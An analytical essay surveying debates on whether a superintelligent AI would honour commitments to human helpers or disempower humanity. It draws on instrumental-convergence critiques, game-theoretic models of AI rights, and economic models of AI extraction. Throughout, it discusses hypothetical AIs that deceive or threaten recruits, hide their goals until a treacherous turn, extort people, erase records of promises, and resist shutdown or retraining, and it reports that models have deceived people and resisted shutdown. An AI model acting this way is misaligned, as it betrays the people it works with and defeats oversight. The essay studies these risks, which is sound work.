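Byrnes counts himself among the pessimists whose motto is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares consider two reasons a superintelligence might keep people alive, that it finds them useful or that it cares about them, and argue that neither is likely.

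They think that an AI able to design its own machines would have better ways of getting work done than employing people, much as most owners of working horses gave them up once they had engines. They also doubt that the AI would care about people even slightly in a way that would save them, because they think training shapes how a system behaves without giving developers much control over what it ends up wanting. Evolution shaped people to seek calories, but people invented sweeteners that have almost none. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might come to want something that merely went along with helping people during training, and it might get more of that thing without people.

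If they are right, the technician's years of help make no difference to her, because she dies when everyone else does.

### What human helpers do in takeover scenarios

In accounts of how an AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone, it starts as software, so it needs human helpers until it controls machines that can build and repair other machines. In some scenarios the helpers think they are doing an ordinary job, such as renting a building for a client they have never met or assembling equipment without knowing what it is for. In others they know they are working for an AI. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his Cold Takes blog, Holden Karnofsky suggests that AIs might recruit human allies by deceiving or threatening them, or by sincerely promising to treat them well once AIs are in charge.

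People have taken power through other people before. In the comments on his post, Byrnes points out that Stalin manoeuvred his way into dictatorial control over 200 million people with only a human-level mind. Once he was secure, Stalin had many of his old allies shot, and people worry that an AI would follow the same pattern.

Recruiting people is risky for an AI that has something to hide. If it has twenty helpers, and each has an independent 5% chance of working out what is happening and reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 64%. The AI therefore has reason to tell each helper as little as possible and to replace them with machines early. Helpers could still reveal what they know after being replaced, so they could be in more danger than strangers. Stories like these can show that a takeover through human help is possible, but they are poor evidence of how likely it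 is, because each extra step makes a story less probable.

### How much instrumental convergence proves

Several philosophers think that instrumental convergence supports much weaker conclusions than its defenders draw. Thorstad criticizes an argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful goal-directed AI and will have strong incentives to do so, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He argues that some misaligned systems will seek power over people, that their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control, and that this loss would be a catastrophe. Thorstad disputes the claims about the difficulty of alignment and about power-seeking, because both depend on instrumental convergence.

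Thorstad and Gallow object that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will try to get. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. An AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the way. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that Carlsmith's argument needs agents that want power enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger requirement than wanting some power.

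Gallow also asks what would follow if an AI's desires really were random. In his model, every complete way the world could go gets a random value, independent of the others, and the agent then chooses rationally. If it has two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it leans toward acts that leave less to chance and, when it faces a series of decisions, toward keeping its present desires and having more choices later. In one illustration, the agent's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow finds no bias toward survival or acquiring resources, and he concludes that these results give Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best.

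By this reasoning, an agent with random desires would be equally likely to pay the technician her bonus or not, because it assigns unrelated values to two futures that differ only in whether she gets it. But the AI that most worries people cares about one thing, such as paperclips, and is indifferent to everything else. Gallow's result therefore counts against the claim that most conceivable desires lead to disaster, but it doesn't show that narrow desires are safe. Developers also don't choose an AI's desires at random, a concern Gallow calls fair but sets aside.

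*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by deriving an AI's incentive without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. It treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

Others have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. In a 2021 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between states, each of which has a reward. They ask which moves are best under most ways of shuffling those rewards among the states. In one example, the agent can enter either of two rooms, each containing several states, or a single shutdown state that it can never leave. Entering a room is best under more of the shuffles than shutting down is, because the rooms offer more ways to do well.

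Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that an agent acts on the values it has, however many other sets of values one could produce by rearranging them. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her has three bad options and one good one, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to choose a bad one. He also shows that the result depends on how one describes the options. If the designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep in various ways, the same theorem favours entering Dreamland and staying there forever. One could object that a sensible agent would treat these states as much the same, but then the number of states no longer predicts what it will do, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

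An older model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, applies more directly to helpers. It divides the world into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will take that region's resources whenever it can gain by using them elsewhere. If it cares about the region only up to some limit, it will still take them when the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. One can treat the technician as a very small region and her bonus as its resources.

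Thorstad finds these results plausible but unsurprising. He agrees that AIs that cared nothing for humanity would not treat it well, and offers the comparison that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He objects that the model gives no reason to expect an AI to give people so little weight. The designers in the model could set the weight high. Byrnes and Yudkowsky would reply that nobody knows how to do that in reality.

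Thorstad expects some misalignment but doubts that it will be severe. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would do this, it refused because of the unnecessary harm. That is good evidence against an AI too literal-minded to see the problem, but much weaker evidence against a conditional cooperator, which would give the same answer. Byrnes's worry also concerns what an AI wants after much more training, and an AI can understand morality without being moved by it.

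Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes, and he proves that if a new position widens this range in every direction, a rational agent will choose it almost regardless of what it wants. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth will choose A, which guarantees a good result, over B, which gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes just one outcome will choose B, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

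Near-absolute power is an exception, because it would let an agent get almost anything it might want. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of AIs that have a good chance of gaining such power. It may be of little use for predicting what AIs would do in a world like today's, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying for it is dangerous. This fits the treacherous turn, in which an AI also causes trouble only when it is likely to win. He adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

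Others question different parts of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent need not protect its goals from change, whereas Gallow finds some bias toward protecting them. This matters to the treacherous turn because an AI that doesn't mind its developers changing its goal has less reason to hide that goal from them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom must first explain what it is to "promote" a goal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that AIs might want power but doubt that they would want it strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare AIs to nation states, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

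Most of these criticisms concern extinction or the permanent loss of human control, so they are less reassuring about the technician's case. Thorstad draws a comparison with people, most of whom sometimes pursue money but very few of whom rob banks. However, many people who would never rob a bank have underpaid someone who couldn't object.

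## The view that self-interest would keep the AI cooperating

Some writers accept that an AI may have strange goals and not care about people, but still expect it to deal fairly with them much of the time, because they think it would usually lose more than it gained by cheating. In the rule for keeping faith with the technician, they set the AI's care for her, w, to zero and rely on her usefulness, b, and the average penalty for dropping her, pL, to keep it cooperating.

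### Crime as a poor strategy

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, applies this reasoning to an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. If it steals or commits fraud, people may catch it and switch it off, and then it makes no paperclips. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can buy or manufacture paperclips openly, and it will probably end up with more of them that way. Barnett accepts that an AI that wanted to steal for its own sake would do so under any laws, but he thinks such goals are rare.

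He points out that people also have different aims, yet mostly live in peace. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that conflicting aims alone do not explain why rational parties go to war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer, and they fight when something stops them from reaching it.

Barnett makes a different argument about a time when people no longer matter much to the economy. Harming people would then be easier for AIs, but he thinks they would also have less reason to do it, because people who control very little can't get in their way. He compares such people to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with anyone else's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, someone who disliked their policies might have a reason to fight them.

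Barnett expects p to fall, but expects c, which is what the AI gives up by leaving people alone, to fall with it. That is plausible for a stranger who asks nothing of the AI. It doesn't help the technician much, because her bonus costs the agent as much in the fourth year as it did when the agent promised it. The comparison with hunter-gatherers is also less reassuring than it appears, because farmers and settlers who wanted their land pushed many of them off it, even though the hunter-gatherers governed nobody else.

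Barnett considers a similar objection, that people kill wild animals by clearing forests even though the animals are no threat. He answers that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and that they might enhance their abilities to keep up with AIs. He also suggests that AIs might adopt a norm against harming weaker agents, since any AI could one day be weaker than a newer model.

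Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett in the same discussion, thinks human society is a misleading guide to whether self-interest would keep an AI cooperating. Most people have never seriously tried to work out how to get away with theft or murder, so their good behaviour is poor evidence that these crimes are against a person's self-interest. They behave well largely because they want to look good to people they respect. Byrnes estimates that about 1% of people lack this motive. The other 99% keep police forces and courts fairly honest, because they will punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. If nearly all agents lacked the motive, there would be no honest majority to enforce the rules.

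He also thinks a selfish AI would not stop at owning property. Property rights would let it make more paperclips, but it might make even more if it also secretly released a virus, since AIs don't get sick. In his example, the AI has a contract with people who are managing their side of it badly. It could double its wealth if they died, and it has a 40% chance of getting caught. If getting caught would mean losing everything, the gamble is worth on average 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now, so it goes ahead. At a 50% chance of getting caught, it would only break even, which suggests that the AI's choice depends heavily on how good people are at detecting such crimes.

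Byrnes replies to Fearon that a settlement both sides prefer to fighting can still be extortion. An AI could demand money in return for not releasing a virus, and people might be better off paying, but it could soon demand more. As AIs grew stronger, they would lose less in a war and people would have less to offer, so the settlements would get worse. He suggests that AIs might eventually offer people a painless death if they don't resist, and that even this could be better for both sides than a war.

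Barnett replied that people adopted property law and contracts because these systems worked, not because they were born with them. He expects rational AIs facing similar problems to do the same. He mentions that many students cheat with ChatGPT because it works, and he expects schools to change the rules until it stops working. He thinks that even if AIs extorted people, they would create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if AIs had never existed, perhaps in a comfortable retirement. The technician would probably compare her situation with what the agent promised her, which is a higher standard.

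Both men expect an AI that doesn't care about people to cheat when it would benefit from cheating. They disagree about how often it would benefit, and neither has measured this. Barnett's argument is most convincing for an agent with human-level ability under laws that people can enforce, which describes the enzyme agent in its early years fairly well.

### Replacing one fight with many trades

Barnett's paperclip AI owns property and makes deals in its own name, which today's law does not allow. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that denying AIs these rights pushes both humans and AIs toward violence. Their argument uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

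Under current law an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals has a strong incentive to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI able to plan will foresee this, which gives it a reason to strike first. People can foresee that as well. In the model, an "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an attack by the AI is an attempt to disempower people permanently. These are the payoffs, with higher numbers better for the side that gets them:

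| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1000, people 1000 | AI 5000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5000 | AI 3000, people 3000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by leaving them alone. If people attack, it gets 1000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both attack and get 1000 each, although they would get 3000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

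Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects people to delete it. Giving it a right not to be deleted works only for some payoffs. The AI must get more than 1000 by obeying people who exploit it, since it can get 1000 by fighting them. People must keep more than 3000, or they would do better to leave it alone. If exploiting an obedient AI yields 5000 in total, people can give the AI 1500 and keep 3500. If it yields 3999, no division satisfies both conditions. The AI might also doubt that people would keep respecting a right that requires them to give up so much.

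Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. A contract in which the two sides promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side, and breaking one is worth only 2, because the court makes the cheat pay. After 1,667 deals each side has made 5001, which is more than it could get from a successful attack. The table then becomes:

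| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1000, people 1000 | AI 5000, people 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, people 5000 | more than 5000 each |

Neither side now gains by attacking a partner that is willing to trade. There is some evidence that economic ties discourage conflict among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, economic ties may work partly by changing how people feel about each other, and the AI in the model has no such feelings.

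The 1,667 deals have to lie in the future, because an AI deciding whether to attack weighs what it would gain only against the trade still to come. In the model, nobody knows which deal will be the last. If both sides knew, each would have reason to attack at that point, then a little earlier to get in first, and so on back to the first deal, so trade would never start.

The model also leaves out discounting, or counting a later gain for less than an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but this is true only if the discounting is very mild. If each deal counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300, and the AI does better to attack. For the series to be worth 5000, each deal can count for at most 0.06% less. An AI that makes hundreds of deals a day could easily be that patient, but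 one that makes a single deal a week would have to value a gain a year away at about 97% of the same gain today. The same arithmetic applies to an AI that values the future fully but sees a small chance, after each deal, that trade will end.

The article acknowledges that mutual attack also remains a stable outcome, because each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. The more future trade is worth to the AI, the more risk of attack it will tolerate. If future trade is worth 10,000 to the AI, it will keep trading as long as it thinks the chance that people will attack is below about 83%. If trade is worth only 5,100, it will attack once that chance passes about 9%. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be large, and add that granting the rights would itself show AIs that people intend to cooperate.

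One worry is that an AI could use its property to become too powerful to stop. The article answers that what matters is whether the AI would still rather trade than attack, and that courts could refuse to recognise the property of an AI that was building up its ability to harm people. It also argues against giving AIs a broad right to privacy or rights to copy or improve themselves freely, because these could quickly upset the balance.

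Salib and Goldstein exclude AIs strong enough to overpower people reliably. Such an AI might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They also say that if people have nothing left to offer, these rights will not protect them, and the AI's best move will again be to seize whatever people own. The AI might buy people's land and minerals, but only until it had the ones it wanted. After that, peace would depend on the value of people's work. Salib and Goldstein expect this work to stay valuable for longer than many people think because of comparative advantage, the gain from leaving a task to whoever gives up least by doing it.

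In the model, all of humanity is one player, so it offers the technician less protection than it offers people in general. The enzyme agent could cheat her without losing its trade with everyone else. The court that enforces the small deals could protect her, and the agent's property would help her there, because it makes the agent worth suing. But she would have to prove that the agent had promised her the bonus, and the only record is on the agent's server.

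### Thompson's four cases

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) extends this kind of argument to AIs that people couldn't defeat. He assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and aims to make paperclips, which require zinc that people own. He then takes away people's defences one at a time and works out whether the AI would still hold back.

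In the mildest case, people can still punish the AI, perhaps by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI would most like to steal the zinc unpunished, but it would rather buy the zinc than be punished for stealing it. It therefore buys if it expects people to carry out their threat, which they will do only if punishing a theft is better for them than leaving it unpunished. Suppose the technician's bonus is $20,000 and a lawsuit would cost her $50,000. The AI can predict that she won't sue, so it keeps the money. Thompson accepts that some harms would go unpunished, and compares this to societies tolerating some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

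He next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere, and that people can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI now has no reason to pay for zinc. It can steal everything, after which people leave and it collects less from then on. Or it can skim, which means taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets in the year it steals everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets each year by skimming. It skims if

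δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures its patience. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain now. The left side of the formula is the future income it loses by stealing, and the right side is the extra amount it gets this year. With the invented values S = 100, T = 60 and s = 20, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5.

If the rivals collude, or one AI becomes far stronger than the rest, people have nowhere to go. For this case, Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with secure control of a whole country has an "encompassing interest" in how much it produces. People who lose everything this year have little reason to produce much next year, so a patient ruler taxes them but leaves them enough that they keep working. The formula is the same, except that T is now the annual tax and s is what the AI can take from people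 who have stopped trying.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up. Some researchers have proposed giving AIs only short-term goals, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI that didn't care about next year would take everything now.

In the model's worst case, the AI has only one chance to take from people and no stake in what they do later. It would steal any surplus, so people produce only enough to live on. The AI can steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay for zinc they haven't made yet. If buying zinc is worth E to the AI and ignoring people is worth I, it pays in advance when β ≥ I/E, where β measures its patience over the short wait for delivery. With E = 50 and I = 30, β must be at least 0.6. A less patient AI leaves people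 alone, and they stay poor. The model draws on the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

The technician could use a version of this. While she is the only one who can run the experiments, she can refuse to run the next one until her bonus is in an account the agent can't touch. She would still be relying on the bank and the law, which are no help against the AI in Thompson's bleakest case. In his model, the game ends once people have delivered the zinc, so the AI never gets a chance to take its payment back. The model also leaves out the possibility that the AI could force people to work.

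Thompson concludes from these cases that the worst outcome can occur only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. If any of these conditions clearly fails, he argues, the AI won't be better off taking everything.

### What these results leave out

The conclusion depends on people having something the AI wants. Where people can punish the AI, they only need to own the zinc it wants. Thompson notes that the threat of punishment would also deter an AI from polluting their environment, so an AI that needed nothing from them might still behave. In his other cases, people have to keep producing things the AI wants. Moving to a rival hurts the AI only because people take their production with them, and a rival has no reason to compete for people who make nothing it wants. An AI can't profit from taxing people who produce nothing useful to it, and it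 loses nothing if they refuse to make zinc that it can get more cheaply from robots. Thompson himself relies on comparative advantage to explain why the AI would go on valuing people's work.

His own formula shows what happens as the robots improve. Suppose that after taking everything, the AI can run the zinc mines with robots, and let s include what they produce. With s at 20, the AI taxes people if δ is at least 0.5. With s at 50, δ must be at least 0.8. Once s reaches 60, the robots bring in as much as the tax would, and the AI takes everything for any δ below 1. People can therefore face the worst outcome even if the AI cares a great deal about the future.

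Patience could make matters worse, because a patient AI has more reason to invest in replacing people. Suppose robots cost 200 to build and bring in 100 a year from the following year. The AI can tax people for 60 a year indefinitely, or it can seize everything now for 100 and build the robots. If the discount factor δ is 0.7, taxing people is worth 200 and replacing them is worth about 133, so the AI keeps taxing them. If δ is 0.9, taxing them is worth 600 and replacing them is worth 800, so the AI seizes everything and builds the robots.

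People can also survive in Thompson's model and still be badly exploited. When they can't punish the AI but can flee, or when a single AI rules them, it never pays them for anything. At best, it takes less than it could. He calls the AI that rules alone a "rational autocrat" and says the same reasoning would apply to a "rational slave-owner", who would provide food, health care and education if these increased what people produced over time. Thompson thinks this would protect people from gratuitous cruelty, but it would not prevent cruelty that raised output.

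The AI's encompassing interest is also in the population's total output. If it feeds people because they work, it has no reason to feed those who are too old or ill to work, unless neglecting them would make the others work less. It could therefore look after humanity for centuries and still discard each person as soon as she stopped being productive.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that doesn't want people's resources but harms them as a side effect of pursuing its goal. He suggests that people might bribe it to do less damage, and that the more damage it did, the harder they would try to find a way to bribe it. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

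## The view that the AI's values and training would decide

Some writers think that how a capable AI would treat people once it no longer needed them depends mainly on what the AI is like, and so on how people build and train it. An AI that wanted people to live well, or that simply would not betray them, might go on treating them decently even when nobody could punish it. These writers think the case for self-interest overlooks this, because it assumes that the AI gives people's interests no weight and so would treat them well only while they had something to offer or threaten. They disagree about how good the AI would have to be.

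### An AI whose goals people set

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks that fears of AI takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. Evolution gave that wish to some social animals, such as chimpanzees, wolves and many people. Orangutans are clever but not social, and LeCun says they lack it. He points out that politicians and executives often have staff smarter than themselves, most of whom don't want the boss's job. He expects people to design AIs to be like those staff members.

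The comparison is not entirely comforting, because some dictators began as trusted subordinates. It also doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on an instinct to rule.

LeCun does have a design in mind, which he presented in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). The AI uses a model of the world to predict what would follow from a series of actions. It scores each predicted future with a task cost, which is lower the closer that future comes to the goal, and with guardrail costs, which rise if anything unsafe happens along the way. It then searches for the actions with the lowest total:

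task cost at the end + guardrail costs at every step

The guardrails are fixed, so the AI can't edit them. LeCun contrasts this with today's language models, which he considers uncontrollable. The news site Crest Africa reports that when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said AIs would need something like maternal instincts, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal. He wanted to hardwire empathy and submission to humans, along with simpler guardrails such as "don't run people over". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the problem to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation.

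LeCun's AI searches for outcomes, which is the kind of system Steven Byrnes expects to be ruthless by default, so how it treats people depends heavily on its guardrails. The task can outweigh even an immutable guardrail. If cheating the technician would cut the task cost by 4 and add 3 in guardrail costs, the planner cheats her. The designers could raise the guardrail cost, but they would first have to decide what the guardrail measures. No sensor can detect a broken promise the way a car detects a person in the road, and a guardrail that counted complaints instead would give the agent a reason to make sure she never complained.

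Empathy is no easier to hardwire. The critique *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes LeCun's suggestion to build in a drive to feel good when perceiving joy in nearby humans. Bostrom's hypothetical AI had much the same drive, which led it to put electrodes in its sponsor's brain.

The designers would also have to decide how the AI treats uncertainty. LeCun says it could plan for the average case or the worst case. If it planned for the average case, it might accept a small chance of ruining the lawyer to get a valuable enough permit. If it planned strictly for the worst case, it could hardly hire anyone, because almost any job might end badly.

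Even if all of this worked, the AI would be subordinate to whoever set its goals, and the technician didn't set them. To show that the guardrails would protect her, someone would have to build such a planner, give it a goal it could reach faster by betraying a helper, and find that it still didn't betray the helper, however hard it searched for a way around the guardrails. In 2024 LeCun was still describing a proposal, and he said that AI was nowhere near human level.

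### A character learned from people

Companies that sell language models use a different method. After a model has learned from human writing, they train it to behave like a particular sort of character. Anthropic, for example, publishes a document it calls a constitution, describing the character it wants its Claude models to have. If this training worked well enough, the enzyme agent would pay the technician for roughly the reasons a decent person would.

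Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between training and evolution suggests that training an AI to have the intended values won't work. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that evolution could not have made people want genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns very early what people mean by "honest" and "helpful", so later training can use those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that an AI could understand honesty perfectly and not care about it, but he thinks that having the concept early makes honesty more likely to become one of the AI's motives. He was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote this, but was speaking for himself.

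He also takes some comfort from how models behave. Fairly basic training has produced good conduct that carries over, imperfectly, to situations unlike those in training. Models have deceived people and resisted shutdown, but he thinks they have mostly done so for reasons a person would recognise, such as finishing a task or protecting a value like harmlessness. He had not yet seen a worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a goal that people would find bizarre, though he said this could change fast. He complains that pessimists treat each bad incident as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat the lack of more incidents as evidence that it is easy.

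That complaint is fair, especially about models too weak to hide much. It is weaker when applied to a capable agent that people can still switch off, because an agent that cooperates only while it has to would also behave well.

Human kindness may also be a poor guide to how long a trained character would last. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed this in 2023 in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Evolution shaped people's kindness before they were clever enough to see every case in which kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano thought this mattered only if kindness was a handicap during training. But he agreed that an AI would stop being kind if it was trained for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability. If the enzyme agent's owners reward it for quarterly profit, kindness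 is a liability of this kind every time it pays a bonus.

A human-like character isn't necessarily loyal. Human writing is full of people who abandon their friends, and even a loyal agent may be loyal to its owners at the technician's expense. Honesty would probably protect her better, because an honest agent doesn't lie to anyone it deals with.

Evidence for this view would have to come from tests in which a model must give up something it was trained to pursue in order to keep its commitments to people, and in which it believes nobody is watching. Developers would need to repeat the tests after each round of training, since some kinds of training have improved models' conduct and others have made it worse.

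### Refusing without affection

Carlsmith thinks an AI could be safe without having human-like motives. He finds it plausible that today's methods will produce AIs with a mix of strange drives, and he accepts that if such an AI remade the whole future to suit itself, people would find the result worthless. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue. Going rogue, for him, includes resisting shutdown and taking over. He thinks an AI could refuse to do these things for reasons no person would have.

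A refusal of this kind concerns the act itself. An agent that won't lie checks whether what it is about to say is a lie and, if so, doesn't say it. It isn't trying to keep the number of lies in the world low, and it would refuse to tell one lie now even if that meant it would tell five later.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to have so many preferences that at least one will be impossible to satisfy fully, so the AI will always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that such a preference gives the AI a reason to take over, but that other motives may outweigh that reason. The AI may be fairly content with what it already has, fear failing, or be averse to taking over in itself.

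In the earlier example, an agent gets 60 by working under its owners' terms, 100 by seizing the business and 0 if the attempt fails. If the agent is also averse to seizing control, by an amount k, then an attempt with a chance q of success is worth 100q − k. When q is 0.9, an attempt is worth 70 to an agent with k = 20, so it tries. It is worth only 50 to an agent with k = 40, which goes on working. An agent with k above 40 won't try even when it is certain to win. Unlike the fear of punishment, k doesn't shrink as the chance of getting caught falls.

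The aversion doesn't have to match any human concept exactly. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which led to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation it meets and that difference leads it to seek power. People also trust each other even though their ideas of honesty differ slightly.

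Carlsmith compares this to software that recognises cats. The software can make mistakes that no person would make, which suggests its concept of a cat is odd, but it still labels most new photographs correctly. Producing the most catlike image possible would be a much harder test of that concept. Carlsmith thinks refusing to betray people is more like labelling photographs, because the AI only has to recognise certain options and rule them out. Trying to create the best possible future is more like searching for the most catlike image, so small errors in the AI's values matter more.

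He takes two problems with rules especially seriously. One is that an AI that badly wants a result may find a harmful route that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose the enzyme agent will never break a promise that is on record. It could delete its record of the technician's bonus and then keep the money. If the agent doesn't see a route as betrayal, k = 0 for that route, and in the example the attempt is worth the full 90.

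The other problem is how much weight to give the rule. An agent with an absolute ban on lying might become so obsessed with avoiding any chance of lying that it hardly says anything. Two absolute bans can also conflict. Carlsmith therefore prefers strong but finite aversions, which a big enough prize can overcome. In the example, k = 40 is enough to deter the agent when full control is worth 100. If the agent becomes capable enough that control is worth 1,000, a 90% chance of it is worth 900, or 860 after subtracting k, and the agent goes ahead. The agent might also follow the rule itself but build another AI that doesn't, unless its rules cover that.

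The King Lear problem makes it hard to test whether the refusals will hold. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith describes the task as generalising without room for mistakes. He doesn't think it is impossible. For example, he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. But for an AI, he would want evidence that it isn't faking its good behaviour in safe tests, and a tested theory of how its conduct changes when it gains new options. Researchers could develop that theory by studying similar but harmless changes.

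He says relying on this for AIs smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous, but he hopes it will be enough for AIs of intermediate ability, which might then help people find a better method.

### Why slight care might be enough

Some people who want to speed up AI development expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out what that would cost it. Such an AI might surround the Sun with machines that collect its light, and it would have to leave a gap for Earth. The gap's share of the Sun's light is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance. Using an Earth radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, the share is

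(6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. For the businessman Bernard Arnault, whose wealth Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, the same share is about $77.

Yudkowsky says that Arnault still won't send you $77, even though Arnault could easily afford it, because being able to afford something is not a reason to buy it. You would also be unlikely to get the money by luck. If Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy about 2.2 billion of them, but there are far more possible things to buy. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people alive, it wouldn't need a large Solar System to support them. Human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is a fraction of the sunlight that already reaches Earth.

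If sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources, though, the AI would need to care about them only slightly to do it. Christiano had made this argument in 2023 in reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which was about an AI indifferent to people. Such an AI would use the living world as fuel, or block the Sun, and it would also want to get rid of people because they might build a rival superintelligence. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain a powerful AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of what humanity has to spend is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He could imagine the chance that an AI would care a little being as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

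Soares agreed that a little care of the right sort would save people. Horses survived the arrival of cars partly because some people liked having them around. But he thought getting an AI to care even slightly was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He found it moderately likely that an AI would care a bit about "something kinda like humans", but in that case he expected it to build an improved version rather than keep the original humans.

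Soares and Christiano continued the argument in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares said that there are many ways to respect someone's preferences, and most of them could turn out badly. For example, an AI might grant people wishes whose results only the most careful would survive. Christiano replied that a person who tried to help a creature and saw that it hated the help would try something else. By the end, Soares had moved somewhat toward the view that an AI with random drives would keep people alive and warp them into something it preferred.

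One commenter applied Christiano's comparison with human kindness to himself. He liked chickens, wished them well and would have spent much of what he owned to end factory farming, but a future without chickens wouldn't bother him. Another asked why an AI with a trace of kindness shouldn't also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano accepted that it might, since he was objecting only to the claim that an AI would almost certainly not care either way.

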